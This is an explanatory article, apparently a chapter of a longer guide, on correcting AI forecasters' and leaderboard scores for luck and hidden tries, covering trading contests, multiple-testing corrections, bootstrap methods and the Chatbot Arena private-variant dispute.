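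In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang and colleagues gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January to March 2026, and all six lost between 16% and 31%. The six also traded on Polymarket for part of that time, and four newer models traded on both sites for three days with simulated money. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues highlight a 6% gain on Polymarket by one of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro. That was the best result among 20 combinations of model and site, two of which involved no trades. Zhang and colleagues caution that market movements alone can explain differences of 5% over three days. In addition, simulated trades always went through, whereas real ones often failed because nobody would take the other side.

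The end date also affects the result. On February 6, Grok 4.20 was 15.5% ahead on Kalshi, after 17 days of correct predictions about weather and financial markets. Five days later it lost 9% in a few hours, when several related bets lost together. If the contest had ended on February 6, Zhang and colleagues would have reported a clear winner with a large profit.

Losses in these contests don't prove that the models forecast badly. A trader must also choose how much to bet and when to sell, and pay trading costs. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that buys a contract for 50 cents when the most anyone will pay for it is 48 cents. The model is immediately down 4%, even if its forecast is excellent. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told ThinkAdvisor that the same models should do better inside a top hedge fund, with better data and cheaper trading.

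### Whether winners keep winning

A persistence test checks whether the leaders in one period also do well in a later, separate one. The analyst records the ranking after the first period and scores every forecaster again using only later results. If the first ranking was pure luck, its leaders should do no better than the others in the second period. If skill stays the same, and the random errors in the two periods are independent and equally large, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the reliability λ, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in skill.

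The errors in two periods won't be independent if one bold bet affects both. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend changing both the forecast dates and the outcome dates, so that each major event, such as a presidential election, influences only one period. In their toy model, a bold forecaster has a one in four chance of being right in two separate periods and a one in 32 chance of being right in five. But among 32 bold forecasters, one on average would be right all five times. Analysts should choose whom to follow after the first period, instead of searching for unbroken records at the end.

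Alpha Arena's first winners did not repeat their success. According to account values published by Aigazine, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek had each lost about 40% in the next season. In a separate stock-trading contest in fall 2025, Qwen Max lost 17%, according to The Asset. These tests are imperfect because the contests involved different assets, and a model could trade cryptocurrency well but not stocks.

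The two phases of Prediction Arena allow a closer comparison, with the same models trading on the same site. Zhang and colleagues report returns for the first phase and for the whole contest, from which the second phase can be calculated:

| Model | First 34 days | Next 23 days | Whole contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% |
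| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% |

The models' rankings largely reversed between the two phases, with a correlation of about −0.8. The two worst models of the first phase lost the least in the second, while the early leader had the second-largest loss. Those two models still finished last overall because of their heavy early losses.

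With only six models, a rank correlation of −0.8 falls short of the usual 5% significance threshold, so it doesn't show that early winners tend to become losers. The weakest models may also have lost less because they were trading less, since Zhang and colleagues mention that decisions about whether to keep trading affected the second phase. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 requires about 29 forecasters. Trading contests rarely have that many, but Metaculus's bot tournaments do.

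A persistence test also has to include the forecasters that dropped out, or survivorship bias returns. The second period must also come after the first, because randomly chosen days from the same period can share market movements with the days used for selection. In tests by the company Everesteer, AI trading agents scored much better on randomly chosen days than on a private test in 26 of 28 runs, according to EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026). Testing them in chronological order gave scores closer to those on the private test.

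## Correcting a result when the number of tries is known

A persistence test needs a second batch of outcomes, which can take months to arrive. A developer who has kept every try, with its score on every question, can correct the winner's result immediately. Some corrections raise the standard for calling a lead significant, and others lower the winning score.

Suppose a developer tests ten variants of an AI forecaster on the same 250 questions and compares each with a crowd forecast. As in earlier examples, each variant's average lead in Brier score has a standard error of 0.0095, and any two variants' errors have a correlation of 0.8. The ten leads are 0.024, 0.020, 0.018, 0.017, 0.015, 0.013, 0.011, 0.010, 0.008 and 0.004. The developer wants to know whether the best variant really beats the crowd, and by how much.

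### Stricter significance thresholds

Without correction, a one-sided 5% test requires a lead of 1.645 standard errors, or 0.0156, so four of the ten variants would pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tries, so each variant must pass a test at the 0.5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the ten separate chances, so it stays at or below 5% however the variants' errors are related.

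The Šidák correction finds the level a at which k independent tests have a 5% chance of producing any false alarm:

1 − (1 − a)^k = 0.05, so a = 1 − 0.95^(1/k)

For ten tries, a is 0.51%, barely more lenient than Bonferroni's 0.50%. This threshold is exact for independent tests and slightly too strict when the errors are normal and positively correlated.

At either level, a variant needs a lead of 0.0244, so the best one narrowly fails. But similar variants mostly do well or badly together, so the ten variants amount to fewer than ten independent chances to get lucky. A test that used the actual correlations would set a lower threshold.

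### Resampling questions with all variants together

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, introduced such a test for economic forecasts. Its null hypothesis is that even the best variant is no better than the benchmark, which here is the crowd. For independent questions, the steps are:

1. Make a table with a row for each question and a column for each variant, containing the variant's lead over the crowd on that question. Average each column and note the largest average.
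2. Draw 250 rows at random with replacement, keeping each row whole.
3. Subtract each column's original average from its new average, and note the largest of the ten differences.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of these maximums that exceed the original largest average.

Subtracting the original averages simulates a world in which every variant ties with the crowd. Keeping the rows whole preserves the correlations, because a surprising event affects all ten variants in the resample just as it did in the data. If the errors are roughly normal, the tests compare as follows:

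| Test | Lead required | p-value of the best variant |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0156 | 0.006 |
| Bonferroni | 0.0244 | 0.057 |
| Šidák | 0.0244 | 0.056 |
| Reality Check | 0.0211 | 0.024 |

The best variant passes under only one of the three corrections, the Reality Check. In his own example, White tried 3,654 models for predicting daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, each using three of 29 indicators. When tested as if it were the only model, the best one had a p-value of 0.11 against a benchmark that used no indicators. The Reality Check raised the p-value to 0.37.

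A team that keeps adding variants can also use the test, because it needs to store only the largest difference so far for each resample and update it with each new variant. White points out that researchers in different places can continue one search this way without sharing their models' forecasts, as long as they use the same random draws.

The table must include every variant that could have won. In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White applied the Reality Check to 100 years of Dow Jones data. They expanded an earlier study's set of 26 trading rules so that the correction would cover the full set of rules from which those 26 had come.

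Very bad variants make the Reality Check harder to pass, because it treats each of them as if it might be as accurate as the crowd. If the developer had also tried 90 such variants with the same standard errors and correlations, the required lead would have been 0.025 instead of 0.021, and the best variant would have failed.

Hansen (2005) proposed two changes, which the lecture slides *The Reality Check and StepM Proceedure* (2014) describe. One is to stop treating a variant as possibly tied with the benchmark if it trails by more than √(2 ln ln n) standard errors, which is 1.85 for 250 questions. That variant's resampled scores stay centered on its own poor average, so it almost never has the highest score in a resample. Hansen warns against deleting every variant that trails, since those only slightly behind could still have won by luck.

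The other change is to divide each variant's lead by its own standard error before taking the maximum. Otherwise, a variant with very noisy scores sets a threshold that a steadier one can't reach. In Hansen's example, one of two models is twice as noisy as the other, and the steadier one has a true lead of two standard errors. Dividing raises the chance of detecting that lead from about 15% to 53%. AI forecasters' scores could differ in noise if some give bolder probabilities than others.

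### Two corrections from finance

Investors face the same problem when they choose the best of many trading strategies. They often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of returns. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) corrects this measure for the number of strategies tried and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution.

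Their method begins with the Sharpe ratio that the best of k worthless strategies would have on average:

SR₀ = S × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/k) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(ke))]

S is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the tries, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. The bracket approximates the expected maximum m(k) from earlier. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

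DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4) )

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio over n periods, g₃ is the skewness of its returns (negative if large losses are more common than large gains), and g₄ is their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are common. The formula assumes that returns in different periods are independent.

The developer can treat the lead on each question as a return. The best variant's Sharpe ratio is then 0.024/0.15 = 0.16. The ten variants' average leads have a standard deviation of 0.006, so S is 0.006/0.15 = 0.04 and SR₀ is 0.063. If the leads on individual questions are normally distributed, the DSR is 0.94, just below the usual threshold of 0.95. If occasional confident but wrong forecasts give those leads a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10, the DSR falls to 0.92.

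The DSR is one minus a p-value, so it does not account for how plausible skill was beforehand. The course notes *Backtesting and Validation* interpret it as a probability of genuine skill after allowing for selection, but a DSR of 0.94 does not mean that the variant has a 94% chance of being better than the crowd.

The probability of backtest overfitting measures how often the top scorer turns out to be a poor choice. The analyst divides the 250 questions into, for example, ten blocks of 25, which can be split in 252 ways into five blocks for choosing a variant and five for checking it. For each split, the analyst finds the variant that scores best on the five blocks used for choosing and sees whether it scores below the median variant on the other five. The probability of overfitting is the share of splits in which it does.

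If all the variants were equally good, this would happen about half the time. In the example, about half of the variance among the ten leads comes from skill (calculated below), and the probability would be around 30%. *Backtesting and Validation* gives a rejection threshold of 5%, so the developer would have to reject the result. But the measure compares the variants only with one another. Ten nearly identical forecasters could all beat the crowd comfortably and still have a probability near 50%, because the choice among them would be arbitrary.

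### Shrinking the winner's score

Significance tests don't say how large the winner's lead really is. Shrinkage estimates this by moving the winning score towards the average of all the variants, keeping only a fraction λ (the reliability described earlier) of the gap. Shared luck doesn't affect which variant wins, so the calculation compares only the variants' individual luck with the variance V among their scores:

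λ = 1 − σ²(1 − ρ)/V

In the example, the variance of individual luck is 0.0095² × 0.2 = 0.000018 and V is 0.006² = 0.000036, so λ is one half. The average lead is 0.014, so the winner's corrected lead is 0.014 + 0.5 × 0.010 = 0.019.

If a developer wrongly assumed independent errors, the estimated variation from luck would exceed the total variation among the scores. The formula would then give a negative λ, which analysts replace with zero, and the winner's estimated lead would be only 0.014. Even with the right correlation, ten variants give only a rough estimate of λ. Shrinkage also assumes that true skill is roughly normally distributed among the variants, which may be false if one of them uses a much better model than the rest. It doesn't remove shared luck, which could have made all ten leads too high or too low.

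### Conditioning on having won

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) corrects the winner's score without assuming anything about how skill is distributed. The method works out what scores the winner could have had, given that it won. It requires roughly normal errors with known variances and correlations.

Let X₁ be the winner's lead and X₂ the runner-up's, with equal standard errors and correlation ρ. The combination X₂ − ρX₁ is independent of X₁, so holding it fixed reveals nothing about the winner's luck. With that value fixed, X₁ is the larger of the two only if it exceeds

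L = (X₂ − ρX₁)/(1 − ρ)

The winner's lead therefore follows a normal distribution with everything below L cut off. The corrected estimate is the true lead for which the observed lead would be the median of that distribution. This estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

In the example, L is (0.020 − 0.8 × 0.024)/0.2 = 0.004. This is so far below 0.024 that the cutoff hardly matters, and the corrected lead is still about 0.024. The corrected 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.043, slightly wider than the ordinary one, which starts at 0.005.

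The winner's corrected estimate depends heavily on the runner-up, and would fall to 0.015 if the runner-up's lead had been 0.023 instead of 0.020. With independent errors and the original scores, the estimate would be 0.011 and the interval would run from −0.060 to 0.041, which is too wide to be useful. Intervals can be this wide when the top scores are close, because the winner may have been very lucky. Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid method that limits the width. Xu and colleagues note another drawback, that each way of choosing a winner needs its own derivation.

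### The m-out-of-N bootstrap

Xu and colleagues' own method estimates the overstatement by repeating the selection on smaller samples. The analyst draws m of the N questions with replacement, keeping each question's scores for all variants together, and finds the best variant in that sample. The analyst then subtracts that variant's score on all N questions from its score in the sample. Averaging over thousands of samples and rescaling gives the correction:

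b = √(m/N) × average(sample winner's score in the sample − its score on all N questions)

The square root accounts for the extra noise in scores from fewer questions. By default, m is N^0.9 rounded down, which is 143 for 250 questions. In the example, b is about 0.004, which leaves the best variant with a lead of about 0.020, close to the result from shrinkage.

The standard bootstrap draws N questions each time, which treats the observed gaps between variants as real, although they are partly luck. Smaller samples of m questions add noise, so equally good variants can change rank more often. But if m is too small, the noise also hides real differences and the correction becomes too large. Xu and colleagues prove that, as N grows and m grows more slowly, the correction removes the main part of the overstatement when variants are either exactly tied or clearly separated.

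The corrections of 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points mentioned earlier came from 14 benchmarks of coding, customer service and other general abilities, none of which involve forecasting. The smallest correction was on WildBench, which has 988 prompts, and the largest was on a LiveBench test with 50 questions. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the two leading systems each dropped from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this correction.

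To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half 200 times, chose the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The correction reduced the average size of the overstatement from 2.38 points to 0.73, but results varied by benchmark. It left the winner's score 3.22 points too high on the 50-question LiveBench test and pushed it to 1.59 points too low on a customer service test.

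Xu and colleagues compared several methods using a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified in which the true scores were known. The typical error below is the root mean squared error, which includes both random error and any systematic overstatement.

| Correction | Average overstatement (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
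| Standard bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Sample splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Shrinkage removed little of the overstatement here, probably because the 173 systems differed so widely in skill that most of the variation looked real, even though the leaders were close together. A developer with a few strong variants and many weak ones would have the same problem. The table also shows that removing nearly all the overstatement still left a typical error of more than 1.5 points.

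### When many questions depend on one event

The m-out-of-N method assumes that questions are independent, but forecasting questions often aren't. Suppose the 250 questions form 25 groups of ten, each about one event, and score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3. As calculated earlier, the variance is then 3.7 times what it would be for independent questions, so the effect of luck is √3.7, or about 1.9, times as large. Resampling single questions breaks up the groups and leaves out this extra luck. If the variants were equally good, the estimated correction would be about half as large as it should be.

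Resampling whole events keeps related questions together, so drawing an election adds every question that depends on it to the sample. When Xu and colleagues kept related tasks together, the correction for SWE-bench Verified barely changed, but on a telecom customer service test it rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points. That test had only three groups of tasks, so they treat the larger figure as a warning about sensitivity instead of a reliable estimate.

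The analyst can resample whole periods when questions are linked by time, such as those about share prices in the same month. White's version of the Reality Check draws random-length blocks of consecutive observations. The blocks must be long enough to cover most of the dependence, so questions that stay open for three months would need blocks of at least several months, and a one-year record contains few blocks of that length.

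Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, measured what happens when analysts treat related tests as independent. They studied leaderboards for models that forecast numerical series such as sales or temperatures. The largest, GIFT-Eval, has 97 tests built from 28 datasets. They simulated equally good models whose results were correlated within each dataset. Analysts who resampled the 97 tests separately would find a false difference 10 to 35% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A method that treated datasets as the independent units had a false-alarm rate of 5.2% on resampled real data.

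With that method, only one of the nine adjacent pairs in GIFT-Eval's top ten differed significantly, and none did after the Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni. For k tests, Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 5%/k, the next with 5%/(k − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. In the example with ten variants, it would stop at the first test, because the best variant's p-value of 0.0057 exceeds 5%/10, or 0.005.

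Sikder and Pillutla also used an exact test that works with few groups. It assumes that the two forecasters are interchangeable within each group, so their names can be swapped, which reverses the sign of all the score differences in that group. The analyst lists every possible pattern of signs, and the p-value is the fraction of patterns that give a lead at least as large as the observed one. With G groups there are 2^G patterns, so the p-value can't be below 1/2^G. If questions are grouped by event, four events can't produce a significant one-sided result at the 5% level, however many questions each one has. Five events are enough for a single try, but a Bonferroni correction for ten tries requires at least eight.

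The analyst should define the groups before seeing the scores, because choosing among groupings afterwards counts as another try. Grouping can also change which differences are significant, even on a large benchmark. On the BOOM leaderboard, all nine adjacent pairs in the top ten differed significantly when Sikder and Pillutla treated its 2,554 series as independent, but only five did when they grouped the series into 23 domains. No resampling method can show how the forecasters would have scored if a single decisive election had gone the other way, because the data contain only the outcome that occurred.

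### Splitting the questions

A developer can avoid estimating the overstatement by choosing the best variant on some of the questions and reporting its score on the rest. This method, called sample splitting, works for any number of variants and any correlation between them, provided the two sets of questions are independent. The developer should therefore put all the questions about one event in the same set, or use later events for the test. Live contests can separate choosing from testing in the same way.

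Using 125 questions to choose a variant and another 125 to test it makes the score noisier, raising the standard error from 0.0095 to 0.0134. The table shows how large a variant's true lead must be for a one-sided 5% test to detect it 80% of the time. The last row assumes that the developer has already chosen that variant.

| Method | Ten tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, 250 questions | 0.032 | 0.039 |
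| Reality Check, 250 questions | 0.029 | 0.033 |
| Splitting, 125 test questions | 0.033 | 0.033 |

For ten similar variants, the Reality Check makes better use of the data than splitting does. The requirement for splitting doesn't grow with the number of tries, so splitting becomes more attractive for large searches. It is also simpler to explain and check.

Splitting also makes the choice less reliable. In the example, a variant chosen on all 250 questions would be on average 0.0046 better than one picked at random. Choosing on 125 questions would reduce that gain to 0.0038. Choosing on 50 and testing on the other 200 would reduce it to 0.0027, but the standard error of the test would be only 0.0106.

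### When each result guides the next variant

The thresholds and resampling methods assume that the developer designed each variant without using earlier variants' scores on the same questions. In practice, a developer often sees a score, changes the prompt and tests again. A held-out set is no longer held out once the developer uses its results to design the next version.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much someone can inflate a result by using the scores of earlier tries. Suppose someone submits 100 sets of random yes-or-no answers to 250 questions and learns only the percentage correct for each set. They reverse every set that scored below 50%, then take a majority vote of all 100 sets on each question. The vote will get about 69% of the 250 questions right, although it has no skill and would get about 50% on new questions. Publishing the best of the 100 random sets would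 give a score of about 58%.

A Bonferroni correction for 101 tries would not catch this. It requires a score 3.3 standard errors above 50%, and the majority vote scored about six above. The correction adjusts for the number of tries but not for what the first 100 scores revealed about the answers. Few developers would do this deliberately, but an automatic prompt search that repeatedly combines the best-scoring prompts can exploit luck in a similar way.

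Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what a leaderboard reveals. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a minimum step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Developers therefore learn little from small changes that are probably noise. One version sets the step at one standard error of the difference between the two submissions, which would be 0.006 in the example. If the best lead so far were 0.017, leads of 0.018 and 0.020 would leave the display unchanged, but a lead of 0.024 would appear. The Ladder protects the accuracy of the best displayed score, but it doesn't give developers an accurate score for every submission.

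The reusable holdout, from Dwork and colleagues (2015), lets a developer test many variants against the same hidden questions. The developer sees only a separate development set, and a program compares each variant's scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the program returns the development score, which reveals almost nothing new about the hidden questions. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden-set score with random noise added. The program also adds noise to the threshold and stops answering after a fixed number of large differences. This method works best with thousands of questions. With 250, noise large enough to protect the hidden set could mask the small leads that matter in forecasting.

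*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SIREN for use after a prompt search has ended. The developer freezes a shortlist of prompts and takes a separate pool of questions. SIREN splits the pool in half ten times, each time using one half to give every prompt a weight and the other to calculate a weighted average score. The reported result is the average over the ten splits. SIREN then uses resampling to produce an interval that allows for uncertainty in both the weights and the scores.

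They tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven models, two search methods and four budgets. The best prompt's score exceeded SIREN's reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. This comparison favors SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's weighting rule. That rule gives a prompt with 30% accuracy only about 5% more weight than one with 25%, so the reference value is close to the shortlist's average. Much of the best prompt's excess could therefore come from its really being better than the other prompts.

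Another comparison by Zhang and colleagues isolates the effect of luck better. They picked the prompt that scored best on half of the pool, scored it on the other half, and averaged the results over repeated splits. The best prompt's score on the full pool was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this average.

SIREN's guarantees cover only the frozen shortlist and the separate pool. If the developer uses SIREN's results to write better prompts, the questions in that pool become development questions, and the next version needs a new pool.

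## Judging a result when the number of tries is hidden

All these corrections need information that outsiders usually lack. The Bonferroni correction needs the number of tries, and the Reality Check needs every variant's score on every question. A reader typically sees the score of one AI forecaster and perhaps a rival's, but not how many variants the developer discarded or how similar they were. The published record gives little indication of how many tries there were, because a developer who wrote three prompts can report the same lead on the same questions as one who searched through 300.

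### Meta's 27 private variants

The best-documented case of hidden tries is on Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each chatbot. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many unreleased variants on the site under code names, while the public ranking showed only the model they released. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, plus 16 more on a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google tested ten. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

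The researchers identified each variant's developer by asking the model who had made it. TechCrunch's *Study accuses LM Arena of helping top AI labs game its benchmark* notes that this method isn't foolproof. But Sara Hooker, one of the researchers, said that LMArena, which runs the site, had not disputed the preliminary findings. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon did not immediately respond to TechCrunch. A Google DeepMind engineer called part of the study inaccurate, pointing out that the company's open-source team had sent only one model, but did not dispute the total of ten.

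In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena defended its rules by saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that helping developers find their best model was good. That is a fair defense of private testing, but it doesn't remove the winner's curse. If developers see the private scores before deciding which model to release, they can pick a model because its score is high.

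The two sides disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer who publishes the better of two scores benefits from that noise. The intervals extended about 21 points either side, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. If the errors were independent, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high.

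LMArena estimated that picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, which implies a standard error of about 5. The identical copies had probably received fewer votes. Singh and colleagues also simulated larger gains, but their paper gives about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that the spread of the simulated scores was arbitrary.

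The inflation shrinks as users cast new votes after a model's release. The operator, now called Arena, marks a score as preliminary until enough of these votes arrive, according to its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. If the old votes stay in the average, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would still leave 60% of the inflation. The policy lets developers test multiple variants privately and does not require them to publish how many they tested.

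Meta's score had a problem besides luck, because the Llama 4 model on the ranking was a version customized to appeal to voters. Meta never released that version, and TechCrunch reports that the ordinary one did much worse. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made the customization clearer. Correcting for 27 tries would not fix this problem, because the score belonged to a different model from the one the public could use.

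### How many tries a lead could survive

Since outsiders can't learn the number of tries, Yang and Chen ask how many it would take for a published lead to stop being significant. They imagine a developer who tests k variants and publishes the best score alongside a fixed rival's score. The null hypothesis is that none of the variants is truly better than the rival. Under this hypothesis, a large lead is most likely when every variant is as good as the rival, so the method assumes that case.

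In their margin model, part of the luck in each score comes from questions that are easy or hard for everyone. Another part is common to the developer's variants, and the rest is the variant's own. Subtracting the rival's score removes the effect of question difficulty but adds the rival's own luck to every lead. Let ρ₁ be the correlation between two variants' scores and ρ₂ the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's. The correlation between two variants' leads is then

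r = 1 − (1 − ρ₁) / (2(1 − ρ₂))

Let z be the published lead in standard errors, and let H be the luck that all the leads share, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Once H is fixed, the leads vary independently, so the chance that all k stay below z is the chance for one lead raised to the power k. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one lead exceeds z. Averaging over H gives the one-factor formula:

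P = average over H of [1 − Φ((z − √r × H)/√(1 − r))^k]

At r = 0, this is the Šidák correction. At r = 1, the variants are effectively copies, and k makes no difference. The published lead survives k tries if P is at most 5%. Yang and Chen's sensitivity curve shows, for each assumed correlation between the variants, the largest number of tries that the lead survives.

When some variants are more alike than others, the formula uses the lowest correlation between any two. Yang and Chen prove that this never understates the chance of a lucky lead if all the variants are equally correlated with the rival. Using the average correlation understated that chance at four thresholds in a test of eight related models on the benchmark TruthfulQA.

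Yang and Chen's effective number of tries also comes from this formula and is based on the lead required for significance. For 27 variants, the effective number falls from 19 to 5 as the lowest correlation among the variants rises from 0.42 to 0.86, with their correlation with the rival held at 0.5.

### A forecasting example

Suppose a developer publishes an AI forecaster whose Brier score on 250 questions is 0.0238 better than a fixed rival's. With the earlier standard error of 0.0095, z is 2.5. A single variant that was only as good as the rival would have a 0.62% chance of a lead this large. With eight independent variants, the chance that at least one would have such a lead is 1 − 0.9938⁸, or 4.9%. With nine it is 5.5%. The lead is therefore significant at the 5% level if the developer tried at most eight variants, including the published one.

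Correlation raises that number. The second column below gives the one-factor formula's result for this lead, and the third gives the effective number of tries for 27 variants.

| Correlation between leads (r) | Tries that a lead of z = 2.5 survives | Independent tries equivalent to 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 6 |
| 0.9 | about 350 | 4 |

If the developer had tried 27 variants, as Meta did, the lead would be significant only if r was at least about 0.74. A reader who thinks the variants were minor rewordings of one prompt might accept a value that high, but it would be harder to justify if the variants used different models and search tools.

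The choice of rival matters too, because r is the correlation between the variants' leads over the rival, not between their scores. Suppose the variants' scores have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. If the rival is a similar bot, whose scores are just as correlated with theirs, r is only 0.5 and the lead survives 11 tries. If the rival is a human crowd with a correlation of 0.75, r is 0.9 and the lead survives about 350 tries. The similar bot gives a lower r because subtracting its score removes most of the luck the variants share.

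Public models offer only a rough guide to what correlation to assume. Yang and Chen studied 12 families of related models on general benchmarks and found that the lowest correlation between any two members' scores was between 0.57 and 0.79, depending on the family. They warn that a private family could fall outside this range. On Chatbot Arena, the correlations between the same developer's models were close to zero, probably in part because the models had faced different prompts and voters. AI forecasters that answer the same questions should usually be more correlated than the Chatbot Arena models were.

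### Leads too small to need the calculation

Many published leads are not statistically significant even before accounting for hidden tries. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighboring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on tests of general ability. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not significant even assuming its developer had tried only one variant. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, while significance required 1.645. Bridgewater's lead over superforecasters, which had a p-value of 0.15, would also not be significant even assuming a single try.

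Hidden tries could change the verdict for the three remaining pairs. The top model led by 2.61 standard errors. If the lowest correlation between its developer's variants was 0.56, that lead would remain significant after correcting for up to 17 tries. The limit drops to eight after allowing for uncertainty in Yang and Chen's estimates of the standard error and the correlation with the rival. The third-ranked model led by 1.81 standard errors, which would not remain significant after correcting for three tries. The second-ranked model led by 3.26, enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 27 tries, but it was too similar to its rival for the one-factor formula to apply at a correlation of 0.56.

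### Limits of the method

The guarantee covers only a fixed set of variants. Like the earlier thresholds, it doesn't apply if the developer used one variant's score to design the next, so it doesn't cover many automatic prompt searches or ordinary trial and error on the reported questions. The rival must also be fixed, because a developer who compares the winner with several rivals and reports the most favorable comparison has made extra tries that are not included in k.

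The standard error also has to allow for related questions. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in one test instead of single questions, the top model's lead fell only from 2.61 to 2.53 standard errors. But for that lead to survive 27 tries, the developer's variants would need a correlation of 0.86 instead of 0.69, mainly because the model now appeared more similar to its rival. For forecasting records, the equivalent is to resample whole events.

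A lead that passes the threshold shows that at least one of the developer's variants beats the rival, though not necessarily the published one. Yang and Chen prove that, with the same threshold, the overall chance of approving a published variant that is no better than the rival is also at most 5%. Their proof assumes that the standard error is known exactly.

A lead that fails the test may still be real. For 27 independent tries, the threshold is 2.9 standard errors, and a forecaster with a true lead of 2.5 standard errors would fall short of it about 65% of the time, even if its developer had tried nothing else. Failing means only that luck and selection could explain the lead, and it is not evidence that the developer hid anything. Testing the forecaster on more questions would help settle whether the lead is real.

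### The file-drawer number

Yang and Chen compare their approach to a much older calculation in Rosenthal (1979), *The "File Drawer Problem" and Tolerance for Null Results*. Rosenthal considered the extreme possibility that journals are full of the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% sit in researchers' file drawers. The calculation gives the file-drawer number, which is how many unpublished studies with an average result of zero it would take to make the published evidence lose its significance.

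Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos (2014), in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, describe the calculation. To combine k studies, an analyst adds their z-scores and divides by √k. Another N studies averaging zero leave the sum unchanged but increase the divisor to √(N + k). Setting the result equal to 1.645 and solving for N gives

N = (sum of z-scores)²/1.645² − k

The combined result of ten studies with z-scores of 2 would stay significant even with 137 hidden studies whose z-scores averaged zero. Rosenthal suggested that publication bias was unlikely to be a problem if this number exceeded 5k + 10, where k is the number of known studies, which gives a threshold of 60 here.

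A common criticism is that the hidden studies would not average zero. If there is no true effect and journals accept only significant positive results, the unpublished studies average slightly below zero. Fragkos and colleagues describe a version of the calculation by Iyengar and Greenhouse that allows for this. With a one-sided 5% threshold, the hidden studies have an average z-score of −0.11. The combined result of the ten published studies would then stay significant with at most 58 hidden studies, too few to meet Rosenthal's standard.

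For the single forecasting lead of z = 2.5, Rosenthal's formula gives N = 1.3, so the lead could withstand only one hidden result, compared with seven under Yang and Chen's method with independent variants. The answers differ because Rosenthal's formula treats all studies as measuring the same effect, so each null result weakens the evidence for that effect. An AI developer's variants may differ in skill, and the failure of a bad prompt is not evidence that a good one doesn't work. Discarded variants matter because each one was another chance for a lucky score. Rosenthal's formula is better suited to repeated runs of one variant, which do measure the same thing, although it assumes the runs are independent, and runs on the same questions are not. Neither method estimates how many results are hidden.

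### What developers could disclose

Readers would not need to guess the number of tries if developers disclosed it. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every private variant's score and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. According to TechCrunch, LMArena said it made no sense to show scores for unreleased models, because the public can't test them. But readers don't need access to the discarded models to correct the winner's score.

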